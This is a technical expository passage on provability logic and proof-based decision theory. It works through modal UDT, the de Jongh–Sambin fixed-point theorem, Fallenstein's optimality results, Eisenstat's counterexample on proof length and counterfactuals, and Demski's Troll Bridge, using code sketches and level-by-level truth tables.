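The upper line is the derivability condition D2, and the lower line is Löb's theorem as PA proves it about itself. GL also has two rules of inference: from P and P → Q, infer Q, and from P, infer □P. The condition D3 doesn't have to be an axiom because it follows from these axioms and rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows.

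A formula without letters, such as ¬□⊥, is closed. Reading □ as "PA proves" turns a closed formula into a sentence of arithmetic, which is either true or false. Letters stand for arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. Fallenstein remarks in *A primer on provability logic* that one can therefore use GL without memorising its axioms. To show that GL proves a formula, it is enough to argue that PA proves all the sentences obtained this way.

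If GL proves P ↔ Q, we can replace P with Q anywhere, even inside a box. P and Q both being true isn't enough. For example, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but □⊤ is true while □¬□⊥ is false, because PA doesn't prove its own consistency.

### From source code to formulas

The example in *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a version of the five-and-ten problem. Without one question whose answer makes no difference, it looks like this:

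```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() == 10 implies U() == 10": return 10
    return 5
```

Let p be the sentence A()=10 and q the sentence U()=10. PA can read off two equivalences from the code:

> q ↔ p
>
> p ↔ □(p → q)

PA proves that q and p are equivalent, so p can replace q inside the box, which gives p ↔ □(p → p). PA proves the tautology p → p and can verify that it does. The right-hand side is therefore equivalent to ⊤, and so is p, which means the agent takes the ten. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the programming language or the coding of proofs.

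In the universe's formula, p is outside any box, because U() runs the agent and uses the result. In the agent's formula, both letters are inside a box, because the agent can only reason about U(). Fallenstein generally requires an agent's formulas to be fully modalized, meaning that every letter is inside a box, but allows a universe's formulas to mention the action directly.

Without this rule, the formulas might not determine an action. Suppose the agent could also run the universe, and its code gave p ↔ q. Together with q ↔ p, this would allow p to be either true or false. If its code gave p ↔ ¬q instead, no truth value for p would satisfy both formulas. In either case, the two programs would call each other forever.

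### The fixed-point theorem

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that the boxes prevent both problems. Let F(p) be a formula in which every p is inside a box. Then there is a formula H that doesn't contain p, has no letters that F(p) lacks, and satisfies

> GL ⊢ H ↔ F(H).

H is a fixed point of F(p). Any two fixed points of the same formula are provably equivalent, so it doesn't matter here which one we use. For example, if F(p) = ¬□p, the fixed point is ¬□⊥. The self-referring sentence "PA does not prove this sentence" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which doesn't refer to itself.

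The theorem also covers several formulas with several letters at once, which is needed for an agent with more than two actions. To apply it to an agent and a universe, one substitutes the universe's formulas for the outcomes in the agent's formulas. Outcomes appear only inside boxes in the agent's formulas, so after the substitution, actions also appear only inside boxes. The theorem then gives a closed formula for each action.

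Barasz and colleagues connect these formulas with the actual programs by proving that uniqueness extends to arbitrary sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves from the source code that the sentence A()=10 satisfies the equivalence, it also proves that A()=10 is equivalent to the closed formula H. Every agent-universe pair written this way therefore has a definite action. Two agents with the same formulas take the same action in a given universe, even if they are written in different languages.

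### Finding the action level by level

There are algorithms that construct H, but a simpler method gives the action directly. It evaluates the formulas on a series of numbered levels. At each level, the ordinary connectives work as usual, and the box follows two rules:

- At level 0, □P is true for every P.
- At any higher level n, □P is true if P is true at all levels below n, and false otherwise.

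If every p on the right-hand side is inside a box, the value of p at level n depends only on lower levels, so we can compute the values in order, starting at level 0. Two examples are Henkin's sentence, which satisfies p ↔ □p, and Gödel's, which satisfies p ↔ ¬□p.

| Equation | Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | □p | true | true | true | true |
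| | p | true | true | true | true |
| p ↔ ¬□p | □p | true | false | false | false |
| | p | false | true | true | true |

For Gödel's sentence, □p is true at level 0, so p is false there. At every higher level, □p is false because p is false at level 0, so p is true.

The value that persists is the sentence's actual truth value, so both sentences are true. PA proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every level, so it proves Henkin's sentence but not Gödel's, which is false at level 0.

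The lower levels don't describe the real natural numbers. At level 0, □⊥ is true, as if PA proved a contradiction. At level 1, □⊥ is false, but □□⊥ ("PA proves that PA proves a contradiction") is still true. In reality, these and all longer formulas of this kind are false, and each becomes false at some level and stays false. As the level rises, a box can change only from true to false, because its content has to hold at more levels. A finite set of boxes must therefore eventually stop changing. If PA proves P, then P is true at every level, so □P never becomes false. Otherwise, P is false at some level, and □P is false at all levels above it. The final value of □P is therefore the correct answer to whether PA proves P, which is the answer the oracle would have given the agent.

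Logicians usually speak of possible worlds instead of levels, and □P is true in a world if P is true in every world accessible from it. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on LessWrong, uses these worlds to track how deeply one piece of reasoning is quoted inside another, from reality to your picture of your opponent to your picture of your opponent's picture of you. A single chain of worlds is enough for closed formulas, but formulas with free letters generally require branching trees.

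### The five-taking agent as Henkin's sentence

Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes the ten unless it can prove that the five pays more, reduces to the first of these equations. We can write it in GL by dropping the limit on its search and letting p be A()=5, so that A()=10 is ¬p. The five's payoff x can exceed the ten's payoff y in only three ways.

| x | y | Sentence that the agent tries to prove | Equivalent to |
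|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | (p → p) ∧ (¬p → ⊥) | p |
| 10 | 0 | (p → ¬p) ∧ (¬p → ⊥) | ⊥ |
| 10 | 5 | (p → ¬p) ∧ (¬p → p) | ⊥ |

The agent's code therefore gives p ↔ (□p ∨ □⊥). If PA proved ⊥, it would also prove p, so □⊥ is redundant and the formula simplifies to Henkin's equation, p ↔ □p. The agent takes the five, and PA proves this.

The agent that searches from the best outcome down behaves differently if it checks the five before the ten. It takes the five exactly when PA proves A()=5 → U()=10. That implication amounts to ¬p, so p ↔ □¬p. With t for "the agent takes the ten", this becomes t ↔ ¬□t, which is Gödel's equation. The agent takes the ten, but PA can't prove that it does, because A()=10 is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA.

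Slepnev's post, published under the name cousin_it, starts with an even smaller agent. It has a single formula, p ↔ □(p → q), where p is the action and q the outcome it wants. The post tries four possibilities for q:

| Outcome q | Agent's action p | Is q true in the end? |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | true | yes |
| ⊥ | false | no |
| p | true | yes |
| ¬p | false | yes |

The agent gets what it wants unless q is false by definition. Slepnev calls this "logical causality". One arithmetical sentence can influence another here in a way that supports decisions, even though it makes little sense to say that 1+1=2 causes 2+2=4. Demski objected that the name suggests one could ask what would follow from any false mathematical statement, such as π=3, whereas the method only deals with an agent's own actions.

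### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is the agent that searches from the best outcome down, written as formulas for any finite number of actions and outcomes. The actions are a₁ to aₘ and the outcomes are u₁ to uₙ, numbered from best to worst. Let Aᵢ be short for A()=aᵢ, and Uⱼ for U()=uⱼ. The agent goes through the questions

> □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ)

outcome by outcome, acts on the first "yes", and takes a₁ if every answer is "no".

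For any action aᵢ other than a₁, the formula for Aᵢ is therefore a disjunction with one part for each outcome uⱼ. Each part is the conjunction of □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) with the negations of all earlier questions. The formula for A₁ has one more part, which is true if every answer is "no". GL proves that exactly one of the formulas A₁ to Aₘ is true.

Slepnev's own version first collects all the provable conditionals and then picks an action with the best outcome, which comes to the same thing. With two actions, p and ¬p, and two outcomes, q and ¬q, of which the agent prefers q, Slepnev gets

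> p ↔ □(p → q) ∨ (□(p → ¬q) ∧ ¬□(¬p → q)).

The agent chooses p if p provably leads to the good outcome. It also chooses p if p provably leads to the bad outcome, unless ¬p provably leads to the good one. For larger cases, Fallenstein's tutorial describes a tedious but certain way to find the formulas: list every possible combination of answers to the questions of whether each action provably leads to each outcome, and run the agent's code on each combination. Two actions and two outcomes give four questions and 16 combinations. Demski points out that this translation fails if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as there are for an agent with a prior over all programs.

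Newcomb's problem shows why only the persistent value counts. Suppose the list of outcomes begins with 1,001,000, followed by 1,000,000, and that for each outcome the agent checks taking box 2 alone before taking both boxes. Since U() never returns 1,001,000, the first two checks amount to testing whether PA refutes each action.

| Level | Does PA refute one box? | Does PA refute both boxes? | Does one box provably yield 1,000,000? | Action |
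|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | one box |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | both boxes |
| 2 and above | no | no | yes | one box |

At level 0, the agent acts on its first question, because the answer to every question is "yes". At level 1, "the agent doesn't take both boxes" counts as provable because it was true at level 0, so the agent takes both boxes. As a result, that statement is no longer provable at level 2, and from that level on the agent takes one box and gets the million.

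The row for level 1 also describes the agent from the previous section that reasons in PA with the added axiom □⊥. This agent can prove a sentence exactly when the sentence is true at every level where □⊥ is true. The only such level is 0, so the agent actually takes both boxes.

### Optimal with the right axioms

Even in an extensional universe, where agents that act alike receive the same utility, modal UDT can miss the best action if PA can't prove what that action leads to. An example combines the five-and-ten problem with the earlier universe that pays 10 only if PA is consistent:

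```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if PA is consistent: return 10
    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so taking the ten pays 10. If modal UDT checks the ten before the five, it takes the ten at level 0 and gets 0, because □⊥ is true there. This one failure makes □(A()=10 → U()=10) false at every higher level. From level 2 upwards, the first check that succeeds is whether taking the five yields 5, so the agent takes the five. If it checked the five first, it would take the ten, but only because it would take the five at level 0, which makes A()=10 → U()=10 vacuously true there.

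Adding ¬□⊥ to the agent's axioms solves the problem in either order. PA with an extra axiom φ proves P exactly when PA proves φ → P, so □(φ → P) expresses "provable with φ" in GL. With φ = ¬□⊥, the agent can prove that taking the ten yields 10, and it does so before reaching any worse outcome.

Fallenstein proved that some true axiom is always enough, provided that the universe is provably extensional. A universe is provably extensional if GL proves that whenever two agents act the same way, the outcomes are the same. Every universe in which the agent's action appears only outside boxes meets this condition. A universe that rewards the agent if PA proves A()=1 does not meet it, because two agents can both return 1 while PA proves this for only one of them.

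> For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get when it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

The proof has three steps.

1. Each action leads to one definite outcome in this universe. Let φ list all these facts: a₁ leads to this outcome, a₂ to that one, and so on. One writes "aᵢ leads to uⱼ" as a closed formula by taking the universe's formula for uⱼ and putting in ⊤ for the action aᵢ and ⊥ for every other action.
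2. Let a* be an action with the best outcome, u*. With φ, PA proves A()=a* → U()=u*. If the agent takes a*, it acts like a program that always returns a*, and provable extensionality implies that it gets the same outcome. So the search stops at this question at the latest.
3. If the search stops earlier, at a question about some a and u, the agent takes a. The conditional it has proved is true, because PA is sound and φ is true, so the agent receives u. Since the search goes from best to worst, u is at least as good as u*, and no agent can do better than u*.

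As with Slepnev's first agent, the third step works even if the conditional that stops the search is spurious.

The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because φ simply states the outcome of every action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reduces the information the agent must be given. It shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any other agent whose formulas follow the same rules, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and let it prove which action the other agent takes and which outcome results. Modal UDT can then take the same action, and its search stops earlier only if it finds an action whose outcome is at least as good.

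Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff simplified the axiom further, to one that doesn't refer to payoffs or actions. Let □ⁿ⊥ be ⊥ with n boxes in front. For every provably extensional problem, ¬□ⁿ⊥ is a sufficient axiom if n is large enough. With n=1 it states that PA is consistent, and with n=2 it states that PA remains consistent with that statement added as an axiom.

This works because the formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false at levels 0 to n−1 and true from level n on, so PA with this axiom proves exactly those closed formulas that are true at level n and all higher levels. The truth value of every closed formula eventually stops changing as the level rises. If n is past that point, the theory proves the formula if it is true and refutes it if it is false. This applies to the payoffs listed in φ too. The added axiom lets the agent disregard the low levels, where provability and truth differ.

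The designer can choose n by counting how deeply boxes are nested in the universe's formulas, since the truth value of a closed formula with boxes nested d deep no longer changes from level d on. The ordinary five-and-ten universe has no boxes, so plain PA is enough. The universe that pays 10 only if PA is consistent has one layer of boxes, so n=1 is enough. A designer who trusts that PA is sound has no further reason to doubt any of these axioms. According to a comment under the same post, modal UDT with the chicken rule should also be optimal in this sense.

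### Problems built against one decision theory

It would be better to have a single n that worked for every problem, but a construction that Fallenstein calls an "evil" decision problem shows that there isn't one. The idea goes back to a LessWrong contributor who described it in words. Choose any decision theory T, meaning a recipe like modal UDT that yields an agent for every universe. Then build this universe, in which the agent can return 1 or 2:

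```
def U():
    if A() == (what T does in this problem): return 5
    return 10
```

An agent that follows T gets 5, while an agent that returns the other number gets 10. The definition of the universe refers to what T does in that same universe, and the fixed-point theorem keeps this from being circular. Because T's formulas are fully modalized, there is a closed formula B for "T returns 1 in this problem", and one can write B into the universe as a fixed fact. The agent's action then appears only outside boxes, which makes the problem provably extensional. The payoff does not depend on the agent's source code, so any agent that returns the same number as T gets 5.

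If T is modal UDT with plain PA, the agent is T itself, so PA proves that the agent acts as T does. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 5 if it returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. The calculation is then the same as for Newcomb's problem with an impossible top outcome. The agent returns 1 at level 0, 2 at level 1, and 1 from level 2 on. It gets 5, while the program "return 2" would get 10.

Suppose modal UDT is given ¬□²⊥ as an extra axiom in the same universe. B has its final value from level 2 on, so the agent can prove that plain modal UDT returns 1. The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 10, as the optimality theorem implies. But modal UDT with this axiom is also a decision theory, so one can build an evil problem against it. The same is true of ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every larger n. No single axiom makes modal UDT optimal in all problems, so the theorem has to let the axiom depend on the problem.

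How much this counts against modal UDT is debatable. The program "return 2" wins, but not because it reasons better, and it would lose in a universe built against it. The stronger version of modal UDT wins because it can work out a fact about the weaker version that the weaker version can't prove. The evil problem therefore looks more like a hard logic question than a test of how to choose. But the universe satisfies the usual definition of a fair problem, because it rewards agents only for what they output. That definition is broader than the word "fair" suggests, since it allows a designer to set the payoffs with one particular agent in mind.

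### From oracles to finite searches

GL describes searches of unlimited length, which only an agent with an oracle can carry out. Barasz and colleagues accept this because proofs about programs that stop after a fixed number of steps depend on delicate bounds on proof length. They expect their results to hold for such programs if one chooses the bounds well. The tool for extending the results to these programs is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

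Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters. The theorem concerns a whole family of sentences P(k), one for each limit k, such as "the agent with search limit k takes the five". In outline:

> If PA proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all sufficiently large k, then PA proves P(k) for all sufficiently large k.

The conclusion is of little use to an agent unless P(k) has a proof no longer than k. PA has one proof that covers all large k. Deriving P(k) for a particular k adds a few lines containing the number k, which takes only about log k characters to write. The complete proof therefore grows far more slowly than k, and a search with limit k finds it if k is large enough.

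For the five-taking agent, the condition of the theorem follows from the code, just as in the unlimited case, so the agent takes the five for every sufficiently large k.

The answer "no" carries over less neatly. The finite counterpart of Gödel's sentence is "this sentence has no proof of at most k characters". It is true, and PA proves it, because there are only finitely many texts of that length to check, but the proof must be longer than k characters. Similarly, an agent that searches from the best outcome down and asks about the five first takes the ten, and PA proves that it does, but not within the agent's limit. A second agent with a much larger limit could find that proof. In the finite setting, a longer search can thus partly replace an added consistency axiom. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved an optimality result for agents with limited proof length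 before Fallenstein found the simpler modal version.

### What the calculation costs

Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. No known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. In *A primer on provability logic*, Fallenstein admits that this "sounds pretty bad" but suggests that the formulas of interest may be short enough that it doesn't matter.

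Once the agent and the universe are fixed, the formulas have no free letters, so a single chain of levels is enough to find out what the agent does, without solving the general problem. Each box can change value only once, and if no box changes between one level and the next, none will change later. With k different boxes, all values have settled by level k. Modal UDT with ten actions and ten outcomes has 100 boxes, so if the universe has none of its own, the calculation needs at most 101 levels, counting level 0. Running the agent's code on the boxes' values at each level also avoids listing all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values.

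Barasz and colleagues checked their results in this way with a program that two of them wrote. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to modal UDT in a few lines of Haskell. On one of the first problems they tried, the program's output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and the mistake turned out to be in their proof.

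## Wrong counterfactuals that survive the repairs

With the chicken rule and a sound theory, each action has at most one provable utility. Fallenstein noticed that this utility can still be wrong, partly because of the chicken rule.

### The worlds in which the agent acts differently

A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others, called nonstandard, also contain elements larger than every ordinary natural number. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model, so it proves A()=a → U()=u exactly when U() returns u in every model in which A() returns a. Fallenstein therefore describes the proof-based agent as judging an action by consulting a set of imagined worlds, which are the models in which it takes that action. If the agent doesn't really take the action, all of these models are nonstandard.

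Some nonstandard models contain an element that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction". This element has infinitely many steps, so it isn't a real proof, but PA can't rule it out. Every model also contains all the real proofs. An oracle inside a nonstandard model may therefore answer "yes" where the real oracle answers "no", but never the other way round.

Suppose Slepnev's oracle agent faces the five-and-ten problem. In reality it takes the ten. In some other model it takes the five, and there are two ways this could come about:

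- The chicken rule applies to the five, because the model contains a "proof" of A()≠5.
- The agent compares utilities and the five comes out ahead. The model then contains a "proof" of some false utility for one of the actions. Combined with the natural conditional, this gives a "proof" that the agent doesn't take that action, so the chicken rule would have applied before the agent compared anything.

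Only the first is possible. The agent takes the five only in models that contain a "proof" that it doesn't take the five. The chicken rule guarantees that such models exist, which is why PA can't refute the action, but in these models the agent acts because of an impossible proof.

This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem, because U() returns 5 when the agent takes the five, whatever its reason for doing so. The odd models therefore give the right utility.

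Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar difficulty for evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by its expected utility conditional on taking it. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks bad under EDT because of the damage that would have caused the agent to take it.

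### Fallenstein's three-outcome universe

To turn the odd models into a loss, the utility has to depend on whether the impossible proof exists. Fallenstein's example has two actions and three outcomes, which we can write as 10, 5 and 0:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if PA proves "A() != 1": return 0
    return 10
```

Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. PA is sound, so it never proves this about an agent that does take action 1, and any such agent gets 10.

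Suppose that modal UDT asks about action 1 before action 2. Its first question is whether action 1 provably yields 10. Action 2 never yields 10, so the second question amounts to whether PA refutes action 2. Action 1 never yields 5, so the third amounts to whether PA refutes action 1. The fourth question, whether action 2 yields 5, always gets a "yes", so the search goes no further. Evaluating the formulas level by level gives this result:

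| Level | Does action 1 provably yield 10? | Does PA refute action 2? | Does PA refute action 1? | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | no | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and above | no | no | no | 2 | 5 |

At level 0 every box is true, so the agent takes action 1 on its first question. But "PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1" is also true there, so U() returns 0. This failure makes the answer to the first question "no" at every higher level. At level 1 the chicken rule makes the agent take action 2, because "the agent doesn't take action 2" was true at level 0. From level 2 on, the agent reaches the fourth question and takes action 2. The value that persists is the real one, so modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5.

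The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where U() returns 0, so A()=1 → U()=0 is true at every level and PA proves it. Yet the program "return 1" gets 10 in the same universe. The last row of the table shows that PA doesn't refute action 1 for modal UDT, so the condition that triggers the worst outcome isn't met. If we hold that fact fixed, action 1 would have brought 10.

If the agent asks about action 2 first, it reaches the same result by different steps. It takes action 2 at level 0 and action 1 at level 1. By then "the agent doesn't take action 1" counts as proved, so U() again returns 0, and the agent takes action 2 from level 2 on.

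Fallenstein's optimality theorem doesn't cover this universe, because the universe is extensional but not provably so. For example, "return 1" and a program that returns 1 if PA is consistent and 2 otherwise both return 1 and get 10. At level 1 both also return 1, but there PA "proves" that the second program doesn't, so it gets 0. GL therefore can't prove that agents that take the same action get the same payoff.

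Adding ¬□⊥ as an axiom helps if the agent asks about action 1 first. The agent then takes action 1 at level 1 as well as at level 0. At level 1 no refutation of action 1 counts as proved, so U() returns 10, and the agent takes action 1 at all higher levels too. If the agent asks about action 2 first, no axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ is enough. The agent takes action 2 at every level up to n, and by the time it first tries action 1, at level n+1, the refutation of action 1 already counts as proved. The successful agent also fails if U() searches for proofs in the agent's stronger theory instead of in PA.

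### Short proofs as a test of genuine counterfactuals

Wrong conditionals might be recognisable by their proofs. In Newcomb's problem, the conditional "if the agent takes both boxes, box 2 is empty" has a short proof from the code of U(), whichever choice the agent makes. PA can prove the opposite conditional, "if the agent takes both boxes, box 2 is full", only if it can first prove that the agent doesn't take both boxes, which may require retracing a long search.

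At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant turned this observation into the conjecture that if the shortest proof of P → Q is much shorter than the shortest proof of P → ¬Q, then Q is a genuine counterfactual consequence of P, meaning that Q would have been true if P had been. Garrabrant deliberately left "genuine", "much shorter" and the choice of proof system undefined, since defining "genuine" would already settle much of the subject. The participants expected the conjecture to be false but couldn't find a counterexample at first, and they began calling it the "trolljecture".

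Sam Eisenstat found one. The universe in Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* is the earlier one that pays 10 only if PA is consistent, with a simpler agent:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10": return 1
    return 2
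```

The agent needs only one question, because action 2 certainly gives 5. PA proves A()=1 → U()=0, even though one would expect action 1 to give 10, since PA is consistent. To see this, let T be PA with the added axiom "A()=1 and U()≠0". The following argument works in T.

1. PA is consistent, since otherwise U() would have returned 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
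3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so PA also proves A()=1.
4. If PA proved A()=1 → U()=0 as well, it would prove that U() returns both 10 and 0, which 1 rules out. So PA does not prove A()=1 → U()=0.
5. T's extra axiom is the negation of that conditional. So PA doesn't refute the axiom, which means that T is consistent.

T proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes T's extra axiom, which is the same as proving A()=1 → U()=0.

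PA has no proof of the opposite conditional, A()=1 → U()≠0. If it did, it would also prove A()≠1 and then, by explosion, the sentence that the agent looks for. The agent would then take action 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood. A finite proof is much shorter than one that doesn't exist, so the conjecture implies that action 1 would have brought 0. The same comparison implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. Someone unsure what to expect in that case might spread their belief over 0 and 10, but it would be strange to be certain of 0.

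Eisenstat also gives a version in which both conditionals have proofs. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to length n. The argument for 0, the wrong utility, still works, and its length grows only as fast as log n. PA now also proves A()=1 → U()=10, which gives the right utility, but only by a spurious proof that traces the agent's run to the end, shows that the agent returns 2 and applies explosion. That proof must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1.

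The limits of what PA can prove don't justify its conditional about action 1. We are confident that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove, so perhaps an expectation based on PA alone should differ from ours. But a reasoner who merely lacked this information would have no view about whether action 1 yields 10 or 0, whereas PA proves the wrong answer.

In Eisenstat's view, the fault lies in step 2, which is "causally backwards". The search causes the action, but the argument assumes the action and infers that the search succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but it is a poor way to work out the action's consequences. Causal models handle the same problem by surgery, which cuts the links between an action and its causes so that supposing the action changes only what comes after it, but nobody had an equivalent for logical facts.

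*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by measuring proof length differently, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built a complete method for assigning values to impossible suppositions based on proof length, which required generalizing the notion of a probability distribution.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Eisenstat's universe, and several of Eisenstat's further results, as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as a flaw in its logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion.

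```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

The agent looks for the action with the highest provable utility. Suppose it searches from the best outcome down and checks crossing first. PA can prove the sentence A()=cross → U()=−10, which we call P.

1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Since "not crossing yields 0" has an easy proof, the agent stops before it considers −10. It must have crossed because PA proved that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
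3. Either of these, together with P, gives a proof that the agent doesn't cross, because U() returns only one number.
4. By explosion, PA then proves that crossing yields 10. This is the agent's first question, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. From 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and U() returns −10.
6. So if P is provable, then crossing leads to −10. In symbols, □P → P.
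7. P, from 6 by Löb's theorem.

The agent proves that crossing yields −10 and that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it doesn't cross, even though PA is consistent and the bridge is safe.

The derivation depends on details of the agent. If the agent asks about not crossing first, it declines to cross at level 0 but crosses at level 1 and every later level, for a real payoff of 10. It succeeds partly by luck, because the conditional that makes it cross holds at level 0 only vacuously. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* raised a similar objection about what the agent does by default when its search finds nothing. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's sensible behavior depended on such a detail, and that the troll can be adapted to the agent anyway. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though PA proves that it doesn't cross, the
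 result is Fallenstein's universe with different payoffs, where modal UDT refuses to cross whichever action it asks about first.

### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Demski doesn't blame the proof-based agent for staying off the bridge. The bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that. One reader of the post found the reasoning sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. The conditional "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" is also sound for a spectator, because someone who knows the agent's source code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion.

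Demski objects to the agent's use of this conditional to predict what crossing would do. The agent is certain of the explosion when it should at most be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. The same reader disputed that description, asking whether someone who jumps off a roof only if they have falsely proved it wise is choosing to be insane by choosing to jump. The comparison supports Demski's complaint more than it weakens it. The jump would be a result of the false proof, not its cause, yet the agent rejects crossing because of an inference from the act back to its cause.

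Demski compares this to judging a chess move. To judge a move, a player has to work out the replies to it. A player who instead thinks "only a fool would play this, so if I play it I'm a fool and will bungle the rest of the game" may reject a winning move, which then looks foolish only because the player never makes it.

The smoking lesion problem in philosophy has a similar pattern. There, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. EDT advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In *Troll Bridge*, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. Demski thinks the likeness is more than superficial, because EDT and the proof-based agent both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it, and looking at the world that results.

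A purely proof-based agent has no way to weigh a small risk. Demski's probabilistic version gives the agent probabilities, with probability zero for anything its logic refutes. If the agent assigns probability zero to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability zero to not crossing, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero.

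Suppose the agent crosses even though it is provable that crossing yields −10. The agent knows that crossing would bring −10 and not crossing 0, so crossing can't have had the higher expected utility. The agent must therefore have crossed under the zero-probability rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. This proves that if crossing provably yields −10, then it does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that crossing yields −10. The agent gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and doesn't cross.

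The agent refuses to cross however small the loss is. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a gain of 10 to avoid it. It can't be sure that its logic is consistent, but it should be able to assign some probability to crossing safely and weigh that against the tiny loss. Its refusal therefore looks like a mistake and is hard to defend as caution.

Experience doesn't reliably help either. If the agent is made to cross at random now and then to see what happens, the troll counts this as a dumb reason too, because the agent isn't crossing because it is a good idea. An agent that knows this can repeat the Löbian argument. If crossing is provably bad, it crosses only by random exploration or under the zero-probability rule, and the bridge blows up in both cases. Demski adds that a logical inductor, an algorithm that learns probabilities for mathematical statements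 over time, may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on every round, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

A simple trial-and-error learner's success at the bridge depends on its starting beliefs. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses on purpose, is rewarded and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only at random, and the troll then blows up the bridge, which reinforces its pessimism. Only an agent that reasons about its own logic becomes certain that crossing will cause an explosion, whatever it believed at first.

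Demski uses the example to test theories of what "would" happen, without suggesting that bridges like this are common. Agents of this kind need the chicken rule, or something equivalent, to block the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which arise in far more ordinary situations. Yet all of Demski's trolls exploit some version of the rule. Demski leaves open whether to conclude that the rule fails and look for another account of counterfactuals, or to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that logical agents will be vulnerable to it.

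### Judging another program

We may also want to know what another program should have done, for example to judge whether it chose well. Soares and Fallenstein write their search as a function UDT(U, A), which takes the source code of any universe and any agent program to find the best action for that agent. For the earlier program that always returns Low, the function returns Med or High, whichever it tests first, because PA proves that the program takes neither action. High is the best action, but even when the function returns it, it does so for a bad reason. An agent's judgement of itself is protected by its power to falsify proofs about its own action, but it cannot falsify proofs about other programs' actions in this way.

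The question about the constant program may not have an answer. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for it to have "chosen" High. If the constant Low appears in several places in the universe's code, the code may not show which of them are the program's choice and which are there for some other reason.

Fallenstein proposed a more cautious definition for judging any agent, including oneself. Action a leads to utility u if PA proves A()=a → U()=u and does not prove A()≠a. For the constant program, this gives no answer about High or Med, which is better than a wrong one. The definition also lets one ask whether an agent could have done better by acting differently. The optimality theorem is about whether a different agent would have done better, and the answers can differ. In a universe designed to give modal UDT the lower utility,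 another program gets 10 while modal UDT gets 5. But if modal UDT had returned the other number, the universe would have given 5 for that number instead, so on Fallenstein's definition modal UDT could not have done better by acting differently.

If every action leads to some utility in this sense, modal UDT provably picks an action that leads to the best utility. If PA doesn't determine what an action leads to, the definition assigns that action no utility, and we shouldn't expect a good choice. For instance, PA proves no outcome for action 1 in a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise.

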